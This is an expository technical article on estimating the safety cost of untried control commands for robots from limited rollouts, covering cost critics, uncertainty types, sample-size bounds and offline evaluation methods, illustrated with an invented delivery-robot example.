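# Estimating the safety of autonomous systems from few rollouts: predicting the cost of control commands that have not been tried

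## What is being estimated

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and drones act on commands such as a speed, a steering angle or a set of controller gains. Before sending a command that a machine has never carried out, its engineers want to know how much harm is likely to follow. They can run a physical machine only a limited number of times, and those runs cover a small part of what it could do. So they use the recorded runs to fit a function that predicts the safety cost of a command in a given situation, and they rely on it for commands that have not been tried. Much of the work on such functions belongs to safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error under a limit on harm. Most of the rest comes from robotics and statistical learning theory.

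### A robot that has never gone faster than 1.0 m/s

One example will do for the whole subject. The robot is an invention, and so are all its figures.

A wheeled robot delivers parcels inside a large building. Ten times a second, its controller sets a command $u$, which consists of a forward speed and a turning rate. The robot's state $s$ is everything that affects what happens next, namely its position, heading, present speed, load and distances to nearby obstacles. A time step has a cost of 1 if the robot is in contact with an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A rollout is a record of the states, commands and costs at each step of one run, which here lasts 30 seconds, or 300 steps. The operators have 200 rollouts, all at 1.0 m/s or slower, and want to know what happens at 1.4 m/s.

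Data from slow runs can mislead predictions about faster ones. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, which is 0.5 m from a speed of 1.0 m/s and 0.98 m from 1.4 m/s. Suppose its sensors detect a low box only from 0.8 m away. At 1.0 m/s the robot always stops with 0.3 m to spare, but at 1.4 m/s it hits the box at about 0.6 m/s. The log of slow runs may contain no contact with a box, and a curve fitted to that log would stay flat past 1.26 m/s, the speed at which the true cost jumps.

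The quantity to predict is the cost return, the sum of the costs that follow from a state after a given command:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k c_{t+k}$$

Here $c_{t+k}$ is the cost $k$ steps later, the horizon $H$ is the number of steps counted, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. If the robot touches a wall 20 steps from now and scrapes along it for 5 steps, the cost return is 5 without a discount and about 4.0 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

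Chance enters into every run, so a predictor usually aims at the average:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ u_t = u,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the rule that picks all later commands. The policy matters because a moment at 1.4 m/s is harmless if the policy brakes immediately afterwards. When the command is a full set of controller parameters, it determines the whole run, so $\pi$ is not needed. A safety predictor is any learned function that estimates this quantity or the probability of failure.

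### When the cost return is a failure probability

Some operators care only whether the robot hits anything. The same sum covers this case if the cost is 1 at the first contact and 0 before it, the run ends at that contact, and $\gamma = 1$. $G_t$ is then 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise. The average of such a variable is the probability that it is 1, so $Q_c^\pi(s,u)$ is the probability of a collision within $H$ steps. Geibel and Wysotzki proved this for runs of unlimited length in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005).

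The equality fails if the run continues after contact, because a five-step scrape then counts five times. It also fails under discounting. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a collision certain to happen in ten seconds scores only $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues more broadly that learned safety critics typically output surrogate values with no built-in link to the probability of staying safe. An alarm threshold of 0.1 on such an output may therefore not correspond to a one-in-ten chance of failure.

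### A limit on the average

Safe reinforcement learning usually states its goal as a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and command, plus chance. The task is to earn as much reward $r$ as possible while the expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\right] \le d$$

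In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require their algorithm to meet this limit in every run of the learning phase as well as at the end. They also point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the unknown system behaves. The same is true of every method for predicting the cost of untried commands.

The limit applies to the average cost over runs, not to each run. A robot that brushes a wall for 2 steps in every run has the same expected cost as one that pins itself against a door for 100 steps in one run out of 50. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a budget of 25 that costs nothing in 90 out of 100 runs and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget. Since costs are never negative, a policy with a mean of 25 can cost 100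 or more in up to a quarter of its runs, but no more than that (Markov's inequality).

Tetteh and Fleming found the same pattern in trained policies. On a simulated navigation task with that budget, policies trained with constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm, had a mean cost of 19 per run, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139, so those runs accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a similar gap within a run, where a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. Even a perfect prediction of $Q_c^\pi$ would therefore omit the spread of outcomes around it.

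### The Bellman equation for cost

The expected cost return covers up to 300 steps, yet it obeys a relation between one step and the next:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c(s,u) + \gamma\, Q_c^\pi(s',u')\,\right], \qquad u' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

The expected cost from here is the cost of this step plus the discounted expected cost from the robot's next state, $s'$, given the command $u'$ that the policy picks there. With a finite horizon, the state must include the number of steps left. For the failure probability, we multiply the second term by $1-c$ so that nothing counts after the first failure.

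A cost critic predicts safety from a state and a command. Engineers usually train it on this equation, adjusting the left side until it matches the right. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, explain why the right side averages over the policy's next command, whereas ordinary Q-learning, which estimates rewards, takes the best next command. The policy picks commands for their reward, and costs are a by-product, so choosing the next command by its cost would estimate the safety of a policy the robot doesn't follow.

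This helps when rollouts are few, because the 200 runs give 60,000 single steps to learn from, though neighbouring steps are far from independent. The drawback is that the right side contains the critic's own prediction, possibly for a command that nobody has tried. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) identifies this as the central difficulty of learning from fixed data. Suppose a logged step had no contact, and the new policy would next command 1.4 m/s. The true expected cost of that command is 0.30, but the critic has no data on it and predicts 0.02. The training target for the logged step is then $0.99 \times 0.02$, or about 0.02, when it should be about 0.30, so the error for an untried command spreads to one in the log.

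Learned critics of this kind go back at least to Geibel and Wysotzki, who defined a risk for each pair of state and action and tested their learning algorithm on the control of a chemical feed tank. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network, which they called a safety critic, to estimate such risk and used it to veto risky actions while a robot learned a new task. Soon afterwards, according to Zhang and Guo, a successor method deliberately trained such a critic to overestimate the danger.

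One of the 2020 tests resembles the delivery robot's problem. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s, then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s under the critic's veto. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often. This is weaker support for a jump to 1.4 m/s than it appears, because the first phase deliberately explored a wide range of actions, including falls, and the proof of safety assumes that the data from that phase cover the states and actions that come up later. Srinivasan and colleagues left queries outside the data to future work.

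Critics have improved since then. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicted failures on flat ground about 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for a rival fall predictor. Outcomes in conditions outside the data remain difficult to predict. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a 2020-style critic on robot-arm tasks and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of unsafe and safe runs it classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. When the scene and task layout changed, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.66 in a simulated block-pulling task and from 0.70 to 0.58 on a real arm plugging in a USB connector.

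### What can be missing from the log

A command is unobserved in a given state if no rollout contains it in a similar state. If the robot has crossed a corridor fifty times but never at 1.4 m/s, then 1.4 m/s is an unobserved command there. A sharp left at 1.0 m/s is also unobserved in a doorway where every logged run went straight, even if the log has sharp lefts elsewhere. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses "out-of-distribution action" for an action that the data lack at a state the data contain.

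An unobserved state is a situation that does not appear in the data under any command, such as a ramp or a glass wall. Mao and colleagues attribute such states to untried actions, chance, and disturbances such as wind or human interference. An untried command can gradually lead to an unobserved state. For example, a robot moving at 0.9 m/s that receives the command 1.4 m/s has gained perhaps 0.1 m/s after one step, so its next state still resembles states in the log. Half a second later it is moving at 1.4 m/s, and since speed is part of the state, no rollout contains the state it is in.

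The operators ultimately want to evaluate a new policy that commands 1.4 m/s wherever the way looks clear, and so issues hundreds of untried commands in a row. Mao and colleagues note that ordinary training never covers the policy's behaviour in unfamiliar states, so the policy can drift further from the data with every step. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how errors accumulate when a policy imitates logged actions. If the policy has some chance of leaving familiar states at each of $H$ steps, and keeps making mistakes once it has left, total error grows with $H^2$. For example, if the chance is one in a thousand at each of the robot's 300 steps, the average run would contain 0.3 bad steps if each lapse lasted a single step, but about 41 if the robot never recovered. This result comes from a related problem, and a robot that can stop and wait will do better, but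 it explains why a small error on single steps is a poor guide to the error over a whole run.

### Lack of data and plain chance

Suppose a predictor gives a 0.3 probability of collision at 1.4 m/s. The operators might have made 1,000 runs at that speed and seen 300 collisions. Or they might have made none, but believe there is a 30% chance that the brakes fade above 1.2 m/s, in which case every run would end in a collision. The uncertainty in the first case is aleatoric because it comes from chance in the system itself, and more rollouts would not reduce it. In the second case it is epistemic because it comes from a lack of data, and one run at 1.4 m/s would resolve it. *JUCAL* (2026) defines the two in terms of a person who knows the true distribution of outcomes exactly. That person would have only aleatoric uncertainty.

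The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the operators can change. A wet patch is unpredictable to a robot that cannot sense it, but partly predictable if the robot has a moisture sensor. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource.

For untried commands, it matters where the new rollouts come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data of the same kind can leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. In the proof, a hidden coin has landed heads or tails. Each observation at a first location is a random flip unrelated to that coin, while an observation at a second location shows the coin itself. No number of observations at the first location helps predict what the second will show, but a single observation at the second removes all doubt. Brakes that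 fade only above 1.2 m/s fit this construction, because 200,000 rollouts below that speed would provide no more information about the fading than 200 do.

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data grow, as is usually expected, when the data come from the region in question. Shithil and Liu trained their critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories from one failure region of the USB task, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell with each increase. Most real cases probably lie between having data from the region itself and having only data that are uninformative about it, since an engineer can learn something about braking from 1.4 m/s by testing it from 1.0 m/s.

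### Why rollouts are scarce, and failures scarcer

Driving the robot at 1.4 m/s a few hundred times would take a lot of human labour, because somebody has to watch it, fetch it, put the scene back and repair what broke. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites one evaluation of OpenVLA, a general-purpose model for controlling robot arms, that took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour, or about two and a half minutes per rollout. Most studies run only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

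Automation reduces the human labor that trials require. Zhou and colleagues' system resets its own scenes and runs about 500 trials a day with roughly three calls for human help, and *RoboDojo* (2026) reports 180 trials in 202 minutes with a standard reset procedure. But these trials use robot arms to handle small objects at a table, and a delivery robot that hits a door at speed could cause costlier damage.

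Failed runs can also take more time than successful ones. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) kept records of a small robot arm that practised unattended. In a ten-minute pilot session, 5 of 11 attempts failed and took 56% of the execution time, because failing attempts tended to run until the 48-second limit. In later sessions, failed attempts took 27% to 36% of the execution time.

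Careful operators also see few failures. If 2% of the delivery robot's slow rollouts include a contact, the log has about four such rollouts, perhaps all with contact at the same awkward corner. Shithil and Liu warn that a model of the system learned from data with so few unsafe examples can underestimate risk in unfamiliar regions and classify unsafe actions as safe. Better protection leaves even fewer unsafe examples. In three-hour sessions on the USB task, a robot learning without a safety filter had 56 unsafe events on average, and one with their filter had 15.

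## How many rollouts are needed, and which ones

Without a predictor, the operators could run the robot at 1.4 m/s until they know how often it hits something. A determined team can manage the few hundred runs this takes for one command, but testing many commands this way would take too many runs.

### Testing a single command

Suppose the robot makes $n$ independent runs with one command and never has a collision. If the true probability of a collision is $p$ per run, a clean record has probability $(1-p)^n$. The operators want to rule out a $p$ of 1% or more, and they accept a 5% risk that luck misleads them. A higher $p$ makes a clean record less likely, so it is enough to check $p = 0.01$:

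$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If a command completes 299 runs without a collision, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%. The 95% means that a command failing in 1% of runs or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. At two and a half minutes per rollout, as in the OpenVLA evaluation, the test takes about twelve and a half hours.

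After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the limit as 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50. Most studies of real robots run 20 to 40 trials, so even a study with no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 7% to 14%. The same limit applies to a predictor calibrated on that few held-out rollouts. A looser target takes fewer runs. In *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean episodes are needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a target of one failure in a billion takes three billion clean runs, which would take the delivery robot about 14,300 years at two and a half minutes per run.

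A single collision raises the requirement for the 1% target from 299 runs to 473, and two collisions raise it to 628. The operators also have to fix the number of runs in advance, unless they use a test designed for early stopping. If they check after every run and stop as soon as the record looks good enough, they are more likely to conclude by chance that the system meets the target when it doesn't.

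Independent runs are hard to arrange. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. If all 299 runs take place on one dry afternoon, they test only one floor condition.

The cost return calls for a different calculation, because a run can cost anything between 0 and some maximum $B$. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity with a bounded range. Let $\bar G$ be the average cost return over $n$ independent runs and $Q$ the true expected value. Then

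$$P\left(|\bar G - Q| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

runs are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. Suppose the robot shuts itself down after 20 steps of contact, so that $B = 20$ without a discount. To know the expected cost to within 1 at 95% confidence, the operators need $200 \times \ln 40$, or 738 runs. Halving the permitted error to 0.5 takes four times as many. Without the automatic shutdown a run could cost up to 300, and the requirement would be about 166,000.

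Hoeffding's inequality often requires more runs than necessary because it has to hold even for the worst distribution in the range, in which half the runs cost 0 and half cost 20. If one run in ten costs 20 and the rest cost nothing, the standard deviation is 6, and the usual normal approximation gives only 139 runs. But the operators would have to estimate that standard deviation from the same runs, and if a short log contains no failures, their estimate will be zero.

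### Testing every command

Ten speeds and ten turning rates give 100 combinations, and running each one 299 times takes about 30,000 runs, or 1,250 hours. If the command is a set of six controller gains, ten values of each give a million combinations, and the roughly 300 million runs would take about 1,400 years around the clock.

Even this gives less assurance than it seems to, because each test has its own 5% risk of passing a command that fails too often. If all 100 commands failed slightly more than 1% of the time, about five of them would pass. To be 95% confident in all 100 results at once, the operators would have to cut that risk to 0.05% per command, which takes 757 clean runs of each. For a million commands, it takes 1,673 clean runs of each. The number of runs per command grows only with the logarithm of the number of commands, but the plan is still hopeless because there are so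 many combinations to test.

A grid also leaves gaps. The robot's true cost jumps at 1.26 m/s, so tests every 0.1 m/s would show that 1.2 m/s is safe and 1.3 m/s is unsafe, but not whether 1.25 m/s is safe.

The grid needs so many rollouts because it treats every command as unrelated to its neighbours. Runs at 1.20 and 1.25 m/s are nearly the same, and a predictor uses this similarity to estimate the cost of thousands of commands from 200 rollouts. But the operators give up a guarantee that required no assumption about similarity.

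When a predictor estimates the cost of untried commands, its accuracy depends on which commands the operators run. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates on the boundary where a robot policy is expected to succeed half the time, because outcomes there are hardest to predict. On a physical robot, about half of those trials would fail, so operators may prefer to start from commands they know are safe and work outwards.

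### Why a safer policy is harder to learn from

A log of 299 runs without a failure is good evidence about the safety of the command that produced it, but it is nearly useless for training a safety predictor, because a function that outputs zero for every command fits it perfectly. The training data must include failures for the predictor to learn where commands become unsafe, and a better policy produces fewer of them.

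Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox and give it a mathematical form. Let $N$ be the number of steps until the first violation of a safety constraint. They estimate

$$F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right],$$

which is 1 if the robot is already in violation, 0 if it never will be, and in between otherwise. It is a failure probability with a discount, so later failures score lower. The simplest estimate $\hat F$ starts $K$ independent rollouts from $s$ and averages $\gamma^N$ over them. If $N$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

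$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat F - F^\pi|}{F^\pi}\right] \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

The left side is the expected error as a fraction of the true value. On the right, $|\ln\gamma|$ is the rate at which the score decays per step of delay, about 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which grows with the spread of failure times and falls with more rollouts. The second term is divided by $\gamma^\mu$, the score of a failure at the average failure time. When failures come later, this score is smaller, so the term is larger.

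A random walk makes the effect concrete. A robot starts ten paces from a wall, and each step takes it one pace closer with probability $p$ or one pace further away. If $p = 0.9$, it reaches the wall after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A safer policy with $p = 0.6$ takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. For 100 rollouts and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rises from 0.35% to 24%. (Yang and colleagues use the same kind of walk, but their formula for the variance has the square of the distance where it should have the distance itself. The direction of the effect is the same.)

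This is an upper bound, though, so a larger value does not prove a larger error. Calculated directly, the root-mean-square error of the walk is 0.27% for the riskier policy and 2.7% for the safer one. The error therefore grows by a factor of ten, while the bound grows by a factor of nearly 70. The bound is loose because its second term doesn't shrink as rollouts are added, whereas the error of a plain average goes to zero.

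The assumptions narrow the result further. The mean and variance of $N$ must be finite, so the robot must eventually fail in every run. This excludes a delivery robot that parks safely at the end of most runs. To show that a safer policy has a larger $\sigma$, Yang and colleagues also assume that the distance to a violation changes by a limited amount per step, that far from danger the time spent on the first stretch is only weakly correlated with the time spent on the rest, and that both policies move closer to a violation at least half the time. The theorem therefore covers safer policies that drift towards failure more slowly, but not those that steer away from it.

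The same problem arises without these assumptions. Suppose the operators estimate a plain failure probability from 1,000 rollouts. If the probability is 10%, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, or a tenth of the value. If it is 0.1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the value itself. The estimate for the safer policy has a smaller absolute error but a larger relative error, and the relative error matters when the operators have to decide which of two rarely failing commands is ten times more dangerous.

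### A policy that looks for trouble

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues train another policy to violate the constraint. Whenever the running share of states judged safe exceeds 95%, this policy collects half of the new samples. The total number of samples stays the same, so the failures replace some of the safe data.

The drawback is that the training data now overrepresent reckless behaviour. To correct for this, each sample from the violation-seeking policy $\pi_d$ gets a weight that reflects how likely the main policy $\pi$ was to make the same choices up to that step:

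$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(u_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_d(u_i\mid s_i)}$$

This is importance weighting. If the main policy would swerve towards a wall with probability 0.1 and the violation-seeking policy does so with probability 0.4, that step multiplies the sample's weight by a quarter. Five such steps reduce the weight to about a thousandth, so the sample hardly affects the estimate. The method therefore penalizes the violation-seeking policy for differing too much from the main one. The weights are approximate because they use only the path that led to a state and ignore other paths that could have led there.

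The test covered 14 simulated environments from the standard Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In eight, a small robot navigates around hazards, and in the other six, a walking, running or swimming robot must keep below a speed limit. Without the violation-seeking policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all environments by the end of training. The policy raised that share about tenfold in most environments. Yang and colleagues also compared estimation errors on 100,000 states in four of the navigation environments. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the policy and spread more widely without it.

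The main policy also became safer. In one navigation task, its average cost fell from 0.61 violating steps per episode to 0.09, with almost no loss of reward, and for a hopping robot it fell from 2.23 to 0.33. Some of the other differences were within the spread between training runs. But more recklessness helps only up to a point. When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted distance between the two policies, the average cost over eight environments rose twentyfold, mostly because of one task in which a car pushes a box.

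The method is meant for training in a simulator, where a violation does no damage. It also uses far more data than the delivery robot's operators could collect. Each training run took two million steps, or about 6,700 of the operators' 300-step rollouts. On a real robot, many of those rollouts would end in deliberate collisions.

### Simulated failures, checked against real rollouts

If the failures have to come from a simulator, the operators need to know how far to trust it. A simulated robot may brake better than the real one. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) allows for errors in the simulator and uses real rollouts to decide whether a policy trained there is safe to deploy. A policy already known to be safe runs the real system while a candidate replacement trains in the simulator, where crashes do no damage. The method estimates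 the candidate's real-world cost from the safe policy's rollouts alone, using importance weights that divide the candidate's probabilities by the safe policy's. The candidate takes over only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit. The bound holds at every sample size simultaneously, so the operators can check it as often as they like and stop when the candidate passes.

How many real rollouts this takes depends mainly on the slack $\Delta$, the gap between the cost limit and the candidate's true expected cost. In the setting of the experiments, the expected number is at least about

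$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\max\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},\ \frac{\Gamma}{\Delta}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted risk of passing an unsafe candidate, $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the weighted cost across rollouts, and $\Gamma$ is how far the largest possible weighted cost exceeds the limit. Halving the slack doubles the second expression and, when the variance is large, roughly quadruples the first.

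This is why the direction of a simulator's error matters. Suppose the limit is 5 and a candidate costs 3 in simulation, so the slack appears to be 2. If the simulator underestimates the cost and the real value is 4, the slack is only 1, and the test needs two to four times as many real rollouts. If the simulator overestimates the cost and the real value is 2, the slack is 3 and the test needs fewer. A candidate whose real cost exceeds the limit has negative slack, and more data won't help it pass. The test's guarantee holds in every case, however inaccurate the simulator is.

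Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators. The "real" systems were also simulated. In two of the benchmarks, the "real" robot's motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in training, which made it easier to exceed a speed limit or run into a hazard. Over 20 repetitions, the method kept to its guarantee of at most a 10% risk of ever deploying an unsafe policy, and it earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe.

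To do so, it used an average of 9.6 million steps of real data in the speed-limit task, or about 9,600 episodes, over a sequence of up to 50 tests. With the settings of that task and a limit of 5, the formula gives at least 850 rollouts for the first test of a candidate whose true cost is 2.5. These rollouts are easier to collect than most because they come from ordinary safe operation. A delivery robot could collect 9.6 million steps in about 270 hours of deliveries.

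The method caps each weight at about 2.7 because a product of many ratios can become enormous. The proof of the guarantee also assumes that no weight ever reaches this cap, a condition the experiments did not fully meet. In the speed-limit task, the cap removed about a fifth of the total weight on average, which can only lower the candidate's estimated cost. If that fifth were missing at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, four times the limit. The held-out checks suggest that no such underestimate occurred, but they were possible only because the "real" system was a simulation.

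Untried commands are a harder problem because the weights divide by the safe policy's probability of choosing each command. If the safe policy never commands 1.4 m/s, that probability is zero, and the rollouts contain no evidence about the command. The method can therefore certify a policy that chooses some of the logged commands more often, but not one that adds a new command.

### Failures from a learned model

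Some operators have neither a simulator nor a log that contains failures. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* and point out that such logs can contain hidden failures. When a supervisor stops a robot just before it would hit a wall, the last recorded state has no cost, even though the robot would certainly have collided without the intervention. A predictor trained on that log learns that the state is safe.

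The method, PROCO, generates the missing violations in two steps. It fits a model of the system's dynamics to the log, using several neural networks whose disagreement roughly indicates the model's error. It also has a large language model turn a written description of the safety rule into a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The language model is told to be somewhat cautious and count near misses as violations. The program should flag all of 100 held-out unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. In one box-pushing task, where the rule forbade coming within 0.3 m of a hazard, the first program flagged only 2% of the safe samples and the second flagged 40%. The third treated anything within 0.45 m as unsafe.

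The method then starts from states in the log, predicts what would happen next under slightly randomized commands, and keeps the predictions that end in a violation as training data for the safety predictor. By default it predicts only one step ahead, which is often enough because the cautious labels have moved the danger zone closer to the recorded states.

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and added the method to three existing algorithms. They divided costs by 10 and counted a score of 1 or less as safe. On its own, FISOR had an average cost of 10.70 and was safe in none of the 17 tasks. With generated violations, its cost fell by 94% to 0.60, and it was safe in 15. They report this as an improvement of over 1,000%, which is the difference between the two scores multiplied by 100.

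The average reward fell too, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where the log's best run scores 1. The other two algorithms showed a similar pattern, and one of them ended with no cost and no reward in a running task. Some of the added safety therefore probably comes from policies that do very little. This may still be worthwhile for operators who have no failures on record. When Xue and colleagues put a tenth of the unsafe data back, FISOR alone still had an average cost of about 7, compared with about 0.75 with generated violations. The choice between the two became a trade-off between reward and safety only when they restored all the unsafe data.

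Looking five steps ahead with the learned model instead of one raised the average cost from 0.60 to 4.41. Nearly all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn, and the speed-limit tasks were hardly affected. Relabelling the log without using the dynamics model gave a cost of 1.27, and leaving out the request for caution gave 1.51.

For the delivery robot, the weak point would be the dynamics model. Collisions are easy to label, but a model fitted to runs at 1.0 m/s or slower has no data on how the brakes work at higher speeds. If the brakes weaken above 1.2 m/s, the model will generate imaginary runs at 1.4 m/s in which the robot stops in time, and the safety predictor will train on those runs.

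## Ways to learn the cost return from rollouts

Once the operators have their 200 rollouts, they must choose what the predictor learns from them. It can learn the total cost that followed each command, build up that total one step at a time, learn how the robot moves and use that to calculate the cost, or learn only whether a failure follows within a fixed time. These methods can produce different predictions for the same command from the same log.

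### Regressing on observed cost returns

The most direct method adds up the costs that followed each recorded step and fits a function $f$ to the sums:

$$\min_f \sum_i \left(f(s_i,u_i) - G_i\right)^2$$

Monte Carlo regression uses the return observed in a rollout as each label $G_i$, so the labels are right on average, however poor the predictor is. But they are noisy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the high variance of such estimates to the many random terms in each return. For example, if a command leads to a collision in one run out of ten, each label is 0 or 1, while the expected cost is 0.1.

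The method also needs complete runs, because the label can be computed only after the episode ends, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. With a horizon of 50 steps, only the first 251 steps of a 300-step rollout have a complete label. If an operator stops a run just before a collision, the last 49 steps have no complete label, though they are probably the most informative ones.

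In a simulator, engineers can reduce the noise by restarting from the same state many times. In *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems*, Allen, Xiao and Rus (2023) simulated 32 random two-second continuations from each state and another 32 from the end of each of those. They used the average over all of them as the label and trained a network with a single layer of 64 neurons to predict it from what the robot could sense. When they let the network take over from a reckless simulated driver whenever the risk was high, the car had 5% to 15% fewer collisions than with two standard safety methods, which were given the positions of all the obstacles but took 20 to 100 times longer to compute. A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, so its operators get only one noisy label per visit. The network also can't compare a command of 1.0 m/s with one of 1.4 m/s, because it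 takes no command as input and predicts the risk of continuing with random commands.

A more basic limitation is that $G_i$ depends on every later command in the rollout. If the robot entered a corridor at 1.0 m/s and then slowed down, $G_i$ is the cost of doing both, so it is the wrong label for a new policy that stays at 1.0 m/s. This problem does not arise when the command is a full set of controller parameters or a complete sequence of commands, because no later choices remain.

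### Fitted Q-evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, wanted to check whether a new policy would satisfy its constraints, using only data from older policies. Their method, fitted Q-evaluation, cuts the rollouts into single steps, each with a state, a command, a cost and a next state. It starts from an arbitrary function $Q_0$ and repeats two operations. First it computes a target for every step in the log:

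$$y_i = c_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s_i', \pi(s_i')\big)$$

Then it fits the next function to those targets by ordinary regression:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(f(s_i,u_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

The target uses the new policy $\pi$, which can differ from the policy that produced the log. Temporal-difference learning uses the same kind of target but makes a small correction after each step instead of solving a full regression. Both methods can learn from incomplete runs.

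The answers can differ from those of Monte Carlo regression, as a small example shows. Suppose a contact costs 1 and ends the run, there is no discount, and the drive to a doorway counts as one step. In one rollout, the robot leaves the loading bay at 1.0 m/s, reaches the doorway, drives straight on and arrives safely. In another, it leaves the lift at 1.0 m/s, reaches the doorway in the same state, drives straight on and hits the frame. The operators want to know the expected cost of leaving the loading bay at 1.0 m/s.

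Monte Carlo regression has one label for that command, which is 0, so it predicts 0. Fitted Q-evaluation starts with $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere. In the first round, driving straight on at the doorway has two targets, 0 and 1, so its predicted cost becomes 0.5. In the second round, the target for leaving the loading bay is $0 + 0.5$, and the prediction is 0.5. For leaving the lift, Monte Carlo regression predicts 1 and fitted Q-evaluation again predicts 0.5. (Each round carries a cost back by one step, so a collision at the end of a 300-step run can take 300 rounds to reach its beginning.)

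The better answer depends on whether the robot's origin still matters once it reaches the doorway. If the state contains everything relevant, both rollouts are evidence about the doorway and should both be used. But if robots from the lift carry heavier parcels and the recorded state omits the load, the two cases differ, and fitted Q-evaluation treats them as the same.

With more data, pooling can make a large difference. Suppose the robot starts 20 times from each of ten places, always passes through that doorway, and hits the frame 10% of the time. For one starting place, the Monte Carlo estimate uses only 20 rollouts and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, while fitted Q-evaluation uses all 200 passages through the doorway and has a standard error of 2.1 points.

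In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) proved that the gain from temporal-difference learning depends on how much rollouts from different starting points pass through the same states. They compared the two approaches on 2,000 runs in a simulated chain of 120 steps with five possible states at each. Temporal-difference learning had about a fifth of the mean squared error of the other approach. For the difference in value between two starting states, its error was up to 100 times smaller, because both estimates rely on the same later states and their errors largely cancel. This is encouraging for operators who mainly want to know which of two commands is more dangerous.

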